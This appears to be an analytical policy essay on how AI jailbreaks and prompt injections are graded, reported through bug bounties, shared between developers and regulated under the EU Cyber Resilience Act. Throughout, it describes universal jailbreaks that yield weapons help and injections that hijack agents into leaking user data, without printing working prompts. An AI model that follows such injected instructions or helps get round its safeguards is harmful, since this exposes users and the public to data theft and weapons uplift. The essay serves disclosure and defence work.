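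According to the article, the four axes also leave out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's production systems than against a customer service chatbot. CVSS scores have a similar weakness, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal patching deadlines on them. A developer could publish the general score and let customers adjust it for their own agents, but many companies never adjusted their CVSS scores this way.

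Another difficulty is that the baseline rises as rivals' models improve. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 one month could be rated CJS-0 a few months later if a competitor releases a model that gives the same help to anyone. The lower rating is correct for deciding what the company should repair first, since its repair would no longer deprive attackers of much. But the public is worse off, because the help is now easier to get.

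Anthropic's draft includes "existing widely available tools", including weaker AI models, in the baseline, but leaves unclear whether this covers what attackers can get by jailbreaking other companies' models. If it does, and someone can jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, one could argue that a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds only what Gemini would not have provided. Every company could then excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to another company's. A better rule would count only what other models provide without a jailbreak.

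0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats shared weaknesses in the opposite way from Anthropic's scale. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, and a quarter of the score depends on the share of tested vendors whose models are affected. If five vendors are tested, a technique that works on all of their models scores two points more than one that works on a single vendor's, all else being equal. The rest of the score depends on the share of models affected, how well the technique adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A serious report probably needs both scales, because Anthropic's is more useful for judging how much one product adds to the danger and 0DIN's for deciding how many companies to warn.

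By November 2026 the idea had wider support among developers. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This group is broader than the one Anthropic started with, but its members all sell AI models or access to them. It also leaves out xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply in its test.

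### The June executive order and its clearinghouse

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA director would decide which models qualified, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

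The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The Commerce Department relied on export law instead, which had a similar effect. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because the legal powers it cited were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

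The executive order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check the findings, and help prioritize repairs and distribute patches. In July, Moussouris wrote about its launch under the name Gold Eagle.

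The order does not mention jailbreaks, and the clearinghouse's tasks are poorly suited to them. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is not a flaw in a hospital's software, so there is no patch to send to the hospital. But if someone used a jailbreak to find a new flaw in that software, that flaw would fall within the clearinghouse's tasks. The clearinghouse could then help repair the software while the jailbreak continued to work.

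Anthropic has promised to fill part of this gap voluntarily. It will take part in the clearinghouse. Separately, it has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. These promises do not bind other developers, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne for outsiders who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

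## Programmes for reporting jailbreaks, and proposals for a shared one

Anthropic pays nothing for the cyber jailbreaks that outsiders find in Fable 5, but it doesn't make them sign a confidentiality agreement, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). For biological jailbreaks, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000, and participants may not discuss what they find without permission, even after the company has fixed the flaw. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) run no bounty for either kind of jailbreak.

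### What the companies accept and pay for

OpenAI pays its largest bounties for ordinary bugs, up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). In March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) invited reports of text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak the user's data or do something harmful. This programme pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

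The hijacking has to be reproducible at least half the time. This makes triage easier, because a reviewer who tries the attack a few times will probably see it work. But the rule could exclude dangerous attacks. An attack that works only 10% of the time can still hijack many agents if the attacker emails thousands of users. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been borderline.

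OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty does not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI may still reward a flaw that isn't on its list if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but few model-level flaws have those. OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks privately. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications for two months, covered the model in one desktop app, and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of its biology questions. On 9 July OpenAI made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, and successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

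Anthropic's biological programme is similar. It looks for universal jailbreaks that get past Anthropic's classifiers and produce detailed answers to a set of harmful questions. Anthropic shares the questions only with accepted participants, gives them free access to a model for testing, and grades their reports with an internal rubric.

Researchers outside that programme can still contact Anthropic. The May 2026 version of its general bug bounty rules, published on HackerOne, excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a different address for the same purpose. In early 2026 Anthropic also had an open form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, for universal biological jailbreaks. None of these routes offers payment for a jailbreak, and a researcher may not know which of them Anthropic monitors.

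A researcher might also wonder whether she could be sued. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its disclosure policy in good faith, but the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The policy therefore doesn't cover the work of finding jailbreaks, even though Anthropic asks for jailbreak reports in the same document. Anthropic probably doesn't want to sue anyone who writes in to help, but it could easily make a clear promise not to.

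The HackerOne rules may also explain why Anthropic paid Guan $100 for an attack it had rated critical. They set that amount for reports that lead the company to document a risk, and documenting the risk was part of its response to Guan. The published version of the rules dates from about six months after he was paid, so this rule may not have applied to him.

Google's bounty programme for AI products pays up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks. The claim about prompt injections seems too broad, since Google paid Guan for one, and Longpre and colleagues found that three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines are in scope. Google handles complaints about the content of a model's answers outside the programme.

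Google leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it doubts that a bounty is the right tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case lends some support to their view. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique within 18 days, though the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often. Google is probably right that the general problem will take years to solve, but a company can pay for reports of particular jailbreaks in the meantime.

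An older Google rule is better justified. Google (2023) excluded from its bounty harmful uses of its AI products that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer that was already online. This rule screens out trivial jailbreaks but does not justify rejecting one that provides expert help with a weapon. Anthropic later used the same idea in its severity scale.

Google asks people to report bad answers inside the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". They had no way to describe the technique and received no acknowledgement. A separate form, for unlawful content, carries a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. These tools are adequate for reporting an insulting answer, but not for reporting a method that works on hundreds of dangerous questions.

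Meta's bug bounty accepts reports of privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as ways to extract their training data (Meta, *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). Meta pays at least $500 for a qualifying bug. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks. SpaceXAI excludes all "model issues" from its bounty and directs people to an email address.

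| Company | Jailbreak reports it takes | Top payment | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Universal biological jailbreaks, from people it accepts | $50,000 | None of her findings |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal biological jailbreaks, from people it accepts | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that she took part |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | Nothing | Her findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
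| Google | Complaints through buttons and forms in the product | Nothing | No agreed terms |
| Meta | None through its bounty | Nothing | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI | Emails to a safety address | Nothing | No agreed terms |

In its general rules for ordinary bugs, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find. But it also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. Anthropic gives other companies 90 days when it finds flaws in their software, and it could accept the same deadline for its own products.

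### What vendors' policies covered in 2025

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied a much wider group of 264 companies, drawn from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, on its website and through search engines. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that build models, about half mentioned AI and 8% lacked a channel.

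They sorted 422 passages from the 48 policies by subject and by whether the company accepted reports on it. Two of them separately classified a sample of 100 passages and mostly agreed. Among policies that address AI flaws, 71% covered prompt injection and 27% covered jailbreaks. Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, were covered least often, at 17%.

The gap between prompt injection and jailbreaks is unsurprising, because a prompt injection that steals a user's mail looks like an ordinary data breach with an identifiable victim, and a security team knows how to handle that. A jailbreak may not affect the company's systems or customers at all.

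Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The comparison probably overstates the mismatch, because the database only includes failures that people notice and report. A chatbot's offensive answer is easy to notice, but a victim of prompt injection may never learn that an agent leaked her files.

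About 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. That is encouraging, but a company can include one and still leave jailbreak research outside it, as Anthropic's policy does. The survey also measured only what companies had written, not what they did. Cursor had also published a policy, but Mindgard waited a month for a first reply from the company.

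The largest developers have since changed their rules, mainly for agents. The clearest example is OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which explicitly accepts reports of prompt injection. For jailbreaks, the main changes are OpenAI's permanent biological programme and Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5. A researcher who gets one of these companies' models to help with another serious crime, such as large-scale fraud, still has no bounty programme to report it to.

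### The complaint about secrecy and self-grading

Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, so Gleave knows the process unusually well, but he stands to benefit if developers rely more on outside testers.

Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak of SpaceXAI's model, Grok. In October 2025 he emailed the company's safety address with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including a partly redacted one showing clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Mindgard had much the same experience with Cursor, but it could eventually publish a warning that users could act on. Barton-Cooper could not safely publish his method, and a warning to Grok's users would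 not have protected anyone.

He and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore reports out of fear of lawsuits, because a record of a known danger can help a plaintiff prove negligence. That is plausible, but they don't show that it happened at SpaceXAI, and an outsider couldn't distinguish it from a failure to check the inbox.

They object that the NDAs, unlike an ordinary embargo, have no end date. The NDA for Anthropic's biological programme covers "even resolved" jailbreaks, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A participant is still bound if the company rejects her report. It is also unclear whether she may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, although Anthropic promises in its rules for ordinary bugs never to restrict such warnings.

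These terms may put off some capable people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site, who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked them why anyone would sign one for the privilege of telling an organisation what was wrong with it. These are only a few opinions, and $50,000 will no doubt persuade others to sign.

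The companies also grade the reports themselves, mostly with unpublished rubrics. A developer that has boasted about its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor, and it saves money by doing so if it pays according to severity. Developers listen to FAR.AI's reports, but they dispute the severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that grading is hard even for people who have no reason to bias the result, which makes it more important that outsiders can see how a company reached its grade.

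Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate slightly when they write that someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely disclose a weapons-related jailbreak. That person can email Anthropic, and could previously use its open form. But Anthropic doesn't promise people who email a reply, payment or protection, so this is a poor substitute for a programme. The complaint seems right for most of the other companies.

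### The companies' reasons for secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that anyone who sees a published jailbreak can use it, for example to get weapons instructions, until the developer blocks it. Blocking it doesn't take back the answers people have already saved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and they cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. They object only to how much more secrecy the agreements require than this risk justifies.

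Keeping a jailbreak secret can still be useful after one company has blocked it, because it may work on another company's model or on an open-weight model, which people run on their own computers and nobody can update remotely. Anthropic also forbids participants from revealing its test questions and the details of its classifiers. If the questions leaked, people could prepare for them and the test would be less informative. The questions could also show would-be attackers which information matters most.

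These are good reasons to keep prompts, answers and test questions confidential, possibly forever. But they don't justify stopping a researcher from saying, for example, that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company fixed it in April. That information is almost useless to an attacker, but it helps governments and business customers judge how often the safeguards fail and how quickly the developer repairs them. Keeping it secret protects the company's reputation and is the hardest part of the secrecy to justify on safety grounds.

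Anthropic has argued that without legitimate channels that pay well, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market, and a company that pays $35,000 for one will understandably want to be sure the finder doesn't sell it again. An agreement not to share the method would be enough to address that concern.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, not the size of the risk. The timing is consistent with this, since the open programme followed the government's action against Fable 5. But it also makes sense to be stricter about what researchers publish on biology, because a software maker can patch a flaw that a jailbreak reveals, and there is no equivalent patch for people's vulnerability to a pathogen.

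### Whether private reporting misleads users

Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity reported the Comet flaws, argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) that private reporting can do harm. His premise is that nobody can fix prompt injection. When a vendor blocks one prompt, people find another that works, often the same day. If the vendor then calls the problem fixed, customers relax although they are no safer. He therefore wants researchers to show successful injections in public, so people can decide how much power to give an agent.

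Bargury compares prompt injection to malware. Security companies quickly share what they know about each new virus so that everyone can defend themselves, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He still favours private disclosure for risky choices in an agent's design that the vendor can reverse. Zenity followed that rule with Comet's access to local files, waiting for both fixes before it published.

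His argument is strong where users are the victims and can do something about the risk. A customer who sees an agent read a calendar invitation and then send her files to a stranger understands the danger better than one who reads that prompt injection is "an unsolved problem". She can log the agent out of her accounts or stop using it.

The premise has weakened since April 2025, because Anthropic's browser agent has become much harder to hijack, partly through better training. This suggests that reporting one attack can help protect users from similar ones. But Bargury is still right to object when a company calls the whole problem fixed after blocking one prompt.

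The malware comparison also supports less publicity than it seems to. As Bargury notes, security companies usually share a file's hash, a short code computed from the file. Antivirus software can use the hash to recognise a virus, but nobody can rebuild the virus from it. A prompt injection has no such safe substitute. Anyone who can read the text can use it, so publishing a working one is closer to handing out the virus. A researcher can usually make Bargury's point with a video and a description, and hold back the text until the vendor has had time to respond.

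Most of the argument for warning the public fails for jailbreaks that produce dangerous content, because the likely victims can't act on a warning. An attacker could use a published method the same day, and only the developer can block it, so the developer should hear about it first.

Bargury's point that blocking a single prompt may achieve very little does carry over. Suppose an attacker picks at random from 10,000 techniques, of which 100 work. He will need about 100 tries on average, or about 101 if the developer blocks one of the working techniques. If only two techniques work, he will need about 5,000 tries, and blocking one raises that to 10,000. The numbers are invented, but they show why a private report can be almost worthless for one model and very valuable for another.

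Barton-Cooper and Gleve report that FAR.AI combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. The developers of those two models need to rebuild their safeguards. A company that instead fixes reports privately, one at a time, could give a very misleading impression of progress. The public should know that the safeguards need rebuilding, and can learn this without seeing any of the prompts.

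### Proposals for sharing reports

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, fixing it at one company leaves the others exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Most of the proposals are meant to get one report to everyone who needs it.

In 2025, Britain's NCSC and UK AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far the methods of ordinary vulnerability disclosure can help with AI safeguards. It suggests principles for two kinds of programme, one that pays for ways around a model's safeguards and one that only takes reports. According to Professional Security, the principles drew on the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and on UK AISI's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public contest in attacking agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports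 Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies thought the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched could be useful, but warned that companies that hadn't prepared properly might mishandle the reports.

It helps that two government bodies treat jailbreaks as something companies should have a process for, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI largely don't. But the principles are voluntary, and even if five companies improved their programmes, a researcher would still have to deal with each one separately.

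*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a more ambitious plan by 34 authors. The plan included a standard report form, legal wording companies could adopt to protect researchers, and a central body to pass each report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI followed in 2026 as a working version of the form and the delivery system.

To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One existing form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Experts who file reports preferred a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail.

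FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who reports such material is directed to the proper authorities and can't continue, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Everyone else sees only the questions relevant to their case, six of which are mandatory. The system then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests who should receive it. The reporter can just download the report, or send it to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases at the same time. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, so a thief couldn't steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it.

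A shared system would spare researchers a lot of paperwork, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that reports can go straight into CERT/CC's coordination process. It is too early to say whether people will report more flaws or companies will fix them faster, and Longpre and colleagues list both as questions for future research. The system can't make a company respond to a report. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, sharing reports widely is also a risk, because each extra recipient makes it more likely that the method will leak. A careful reporter would send working details only to the affected developers and leave those details out of any copy that goes to a public database.

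Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can also share reports with each other under an agreement the Forum arranged. If they use it well, a researcher could report a jailbreak to one company and let that company warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Those figures would be useful because Longpre and colleagues had found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. SpaceXAI is among the developers that most need the warnings, but it isn't a member.

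Mozilla's 0DIN already does part of this work from outside the companies. It runs a bounty for flaws in many vendors' models and lists Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM and Meta among them. But it also limits which reports it accepts. For some products, for example, it refuses reports of jailbreaks that only get a model to discuss illegal drugs.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, in the long term, an organisation modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept jailbreaks all year from researchers whose identity it had checked, and grade each jailbreak with a rubric that all the main developers helped to write. It would tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish and pay them from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it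 received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

This would deal with most of their complaints. A researcher ignored by SpaceXAI would have someone else to turn to, a developer couldn't quietly downgrade a report, and another company with the same weakness would hear about it without depending on a competitor. The Treasury's clearinghouse under the June executive order coordinates repairs to vulnerable software, so it doesn't fill this role.

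The organisation would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, so a careless employee or a break-in could expose all of them. It could reduce this risk by deleting the details once the developers have them, but that would make it harder to check later that a fix still works. FLARE-AI avoids the risk by storing nothing, but this also means it can't grade or follow up a report.

Developers may also have some influence over the grades if they pay for the bounties and help write the rubric. A levy that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes a result would help. The appeals process that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for companies that grade their own reports would help too. Under that process, an independent expert checks the grade, and the company publishes how often it overrules the expert.

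The hardest choice is when to tell governments. After the order against Fable 5, a company might reasonably fear a system that alerts officials at the same time as its own engineers. But officials are supposed to protect the people a jailbreak puts at risk, and those people have no other way of finding out about it. A clearinghouse could grade the jailbreak and explain the grade in its first notice, taking a day or two to do so if nothing suggests an attack is under way. Officials might still overreact, but they would have more information than they did with Amazon's finding.

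Developers can improve their own programmes without waiting for a shared one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to publish their rubrics, keep their programmes open all year and narrow their NDAs. OpenAI had already made its biology programme year-round a few weeks earlier. A detailed rubric for biological weapons might show an attacker which steps are hardest, so a developer could publish the general criteria and show the rest only to vetted experts.

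### What researchers can publish, and when

Some information about a jailbreak is more dangerous than the rest, but the NDAs restrict all of it equally. A report contains at least four pieces of information: that the flaw exists, how severe it is, what type of technique it uses, and the working details. Each helps attackers more than the one before, so each can become public on a different date.

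Some evaluators already work roughly this way. The non-profit Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, adopted in August 2026, treats universal jailbreaks like ordinary security vulnerabilities. Transluce tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making an honest effort. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same flaw. It withholds details that would mainly help attackers, such as those that would let someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and sets no date for releasing them.

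The table below applies the same reasoning to the two main kinds of flaw. The dates are adapted from Transluce and Project Zero, and reasonable people might move them by a few weeks.

| Information | Prompt injection that endangers users | Jailbreak that gives help with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | At once if users can protect themselves, otherwise within about a week | Within about a week of the report |
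| Its severity | With the first warning | Once someone has graded it |
| The general kind of technique | With the first warning, if users need it to protect themselves | After the fix, or after 60 days |
| The working details | After the fix, or after 90 days | To affected developers and trusted testers only |

Announcing only that a jailbreak exists tells attackers very little, because they already know that testers have found universal jailbreaks in the most advanced models. The announcement would be useful to a business deciding which model to build on, or a government deciding which to test. Project Zero already publishes similar notices about software flaws, although these can reveal more because they may tell a skilled attacker where to look.

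Publishing the severity grade is a little more sensitive, because attackers could use a high grade to choose a target. But FAR.AI has already published how cheaply it broke two named models, and attackers can read that. If the researcher and the developer disagree about the grade, they can publish both grades with their reasons.

The general kind of technique should stay private longer. A phrase such as "disguises the request as a translation" could save an attacker weeks if the method still works. Once the developer has blocked it, other developers and academic researchers can use the description to look for the same weakness elsewhere. Sixty days is a compromise, and a developer close to a real fix should get more time. The public discussion of Amazon's technique was a special case because Fable 5 was offline, so nobody could try the technique on it.

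Working details of a weapons-related jailbreak should normally stay unpublished even after a fix, because the same method may work on an open-weight model that nobody can update. Since this prevents outsiders from testing the fix, the developer should let at least one independent tester try the original method, with variations, and publish the result. A narrow cyber jailbreak that reveals nothing a free tool wouldn't doesn't need this caution, and the researcher can publish everything once the company has had time to respond.

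These dates would require companies to change their agreements. Under the current biological agreements, a researcher needs the company's consent even to announce that a flaw exists, although such an announcement is close to harmless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version would still require her to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but would let her describe her work in general terms after the fix or a reasonable period. It would also let her report the jailbreak to governments and other developers.

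Transluce may skip the private warning when a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy or has retaliated against researchers. That is fair when the developer's customers can protect themselves. But if the flaw is a weapons-related jailbreak, the harm from skipping the warning would fall mostly on people with no connection to the developer, so the developer should still get a private warning first, however badly it has treated researchers.

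A company that ignores reports is harder to deal with. Mindgard could put pressure on Cursor by publishing everything, but a researcher whose jailbreak gets a model to help with chemical weapons can't responsibly threaten to do the same. She can publish the date of her report, the severity of the flaw and the fact that the company hasn't replied, and give the details to a government testing body such as CAISI or UK AISI. That creates less pressure than full publication would, and some companies may tolerate it.

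## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and other legal duties

A company that ignores a researcher's report often breaks no law. But from 11 December 2027, companies that sell software in the European Union will have to give researchers a way to report vulnerabilities, deal with the serious ones without delay, and tell users when a fix is available. Since 11 September 2026, these companies have had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in their product.

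Both duties come from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847. The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### Which agents the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that can connect to a device or network and that a company supplies commercially, even for free. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. As CMS points out, this includes a company that builds somebody else's AI model into its product. Cursor would therefore be responsible for its editor no matter whose model it used.

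The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* notes that formal adoption must wait for the translations. The EU has narrowed the Act slightly since passing it by excluding motorcycles and similar vehicles, which doesn't affect agents.

The Cyber Resilience Act clearly covers a coding agent that a programmer installs on her computer. It also covers browser extensions, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says are named in the final guidance. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, because the software runs on the company's servers and users never have a copy.

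The Act also covers a manufacturer's own servers if its product needs them to perform one of its functions. Claude Code can do very little without Anthropic's model, so the service that runs the model is probably covered along with the program. When Cursor uses another company's model, the service that runs it probably isn't covered as part of Cursor, because the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. Both conclusions are inferred from the Act's definition, because the Commission's five worked examples, which include a banking app and a thermostat, don't include an agent.

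The Act covers the website chatbot's servers if the company also offers the chatbot as a phone app. A flaw on those servers could then be covered for customers who use the app but not for those who use the website. The difference may not matter much in practice, since one repair on the server would protect both.

The Act lets companies release unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for the limited time that testing requires and with a visible notice of the noncompliance. Companies might try to use this exemption to avoid the Act by calling an agent a beta. The exemption would suit Anthropic's first pilot with 1,000 customers better than a beta open to every paying subscriber.

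Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties until somebody substantially modifies them. Even then, the manufacturer doesn't have to bring the whole product into compliance, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Agents change so often that the exemption may not last long. An update may count as a substantial modification if it adds interfaces that outsiders can reach, so letting an editor's agent browse the web probably would count. It is unclear whether replacing its model with a newer one would.

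### What manufacturers must do from December 2027

The Act's first annex lists requirements for the product and for how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. Where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows the product requirements apply, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market, and its default settings must be secure. The manufacturer must also limit the ways an attacker can reach the product and reduce the damage an attack can do. These last two requirements turn much of the voluntary advice on containing prompt injection into law, though in very general terms.

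After release, the manufacturer must test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities "without delay" in proportion to the risk, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. It must have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Cursor, whose automated invitation to Mindgard failed, would have needed another way for people to reach its staff.

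Once an update is available, the manufacturer must also publish a description of the flaw, its severity, and enough information for users to tell whether they are affected. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if it can justify the delay. Cursor fixed the flaw in its command-line agent in three days but did not publish an advisory, which would probably have broken this rule.

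The publication rule depends on an update, so it helps less with a flaw that no update will remove. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which do not represent its official position, say that a remedy can be something other than a patch, such as advice on a workaround, a change to the manual, or instructions for switching off a feature. The Act also requires product instructions to mention known or foreseeable circumstances that may create significant cybersecurity risks. That should cover prompt injection, but a manufacturer could comply without publishing an attack success rate.

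### Whether prompt injection is a "known exploitable vulnerability"

If prompt injection is a known exploitable vulnerability and the ban on such vulnerabilities is absolute, nobody could lawfully put a new agent on the EU market after December 2027. The Act's definitions make it fairly easy to argue that prompt injection is such a vulnerability.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent's tendency to obey hidden instructions is plainly a susceptibility. The definition doesn't require a weakness to be unusual or fixable, so it applies even if, as NVIDIA objects, every model has the same tendency.

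A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The Commission's FAQs give the example of a phone that an attacker could break into only by opening it and using a laser. A manufacturer might reasonably decide that this vulnerability isn't exploitable. Sending someone a calendar invitation that contains a prompt injection is much easier. But according to the FAQs, exploitability also depends on the access an attacker needs and any other protections in place. A company whose agent can't send data anywhere could argue that attackers can't use an injection effectively, even if the model sometimes follows one.

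The Act doesn't explain when a manufacturer "knows" of a vulnerability. The March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats a listing in a public database as enough. A researcher's private report, prominent press coverage or the company's own tests may also be enough, once the company has had time to check that the problem is real. A company that has published how often attacks on its agent succeed would struggle to claim that it didn't know about the vulnerability.

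Lawyers' accounts of the final guidance suggest that the ban is not absolute. Orrick explains that manufacturers can't eliminate all risk, but may sell a product only if they have sufficiently addressed the risks that remain. If the available measures aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) adds that a manufacturer may weigh the danger of a known flaw against a genuine reason for delay, such as releasing several fixes together. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's tolerance for risk are not sufficient reasons by themselves.

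Those reasons for delay assume that a fix is coming. Freshfields also describes practical guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that fits model-level flaws better. Under it, a manufacturer can accept a risk for a defined period if it records the reasons, names someone responsible and sets a review date.

CMS takes a slightly different view. It writes that when a product uses a commercial model, the vulnerability typically lies in how the manufacturer connected the model to documents, email or web pages, and gives indirect prompt injection as an example. On this view, the manufacturer can do something about the vulnerability because it chose the connections. CMS does not say whether such a flaw is a known exploitable vulnerability.

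Agent makers may prefer to argue that a requirement is incompatible with the nature of their product. The guidance allows this if the manufacturer documents the constraint and compensates for it in other ways. But Orrick describes this option in connection with complex systems that are hard to modify, such as those tied to old infrastructure. A company that recently chose to connect a model to people's inboxes has a weaker case.

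The risk-based reading seems the most sensible, and it would still rule out some products. A manufacturer that let an agent read local files without needing to, as Comet did, would struggle to show that it had sufficiently addressed the risk. The manufacturer of an email assistant that asks the user before sending anything to a new address would have a much better case.

No court or regulator has decided any of this, because the requirement isn't in force yet. No authority has said what success rate would be acceptable or whether a warning to users counts towards meeting the requirement. The Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance. The FAQs expect recalls only in exceptional cases, particularly for hardware.

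### What companies must already report

The reporting duties apply to every covered product, including those sold before the Act and those the manufacturer no longer supports. The first duty is to report an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission.

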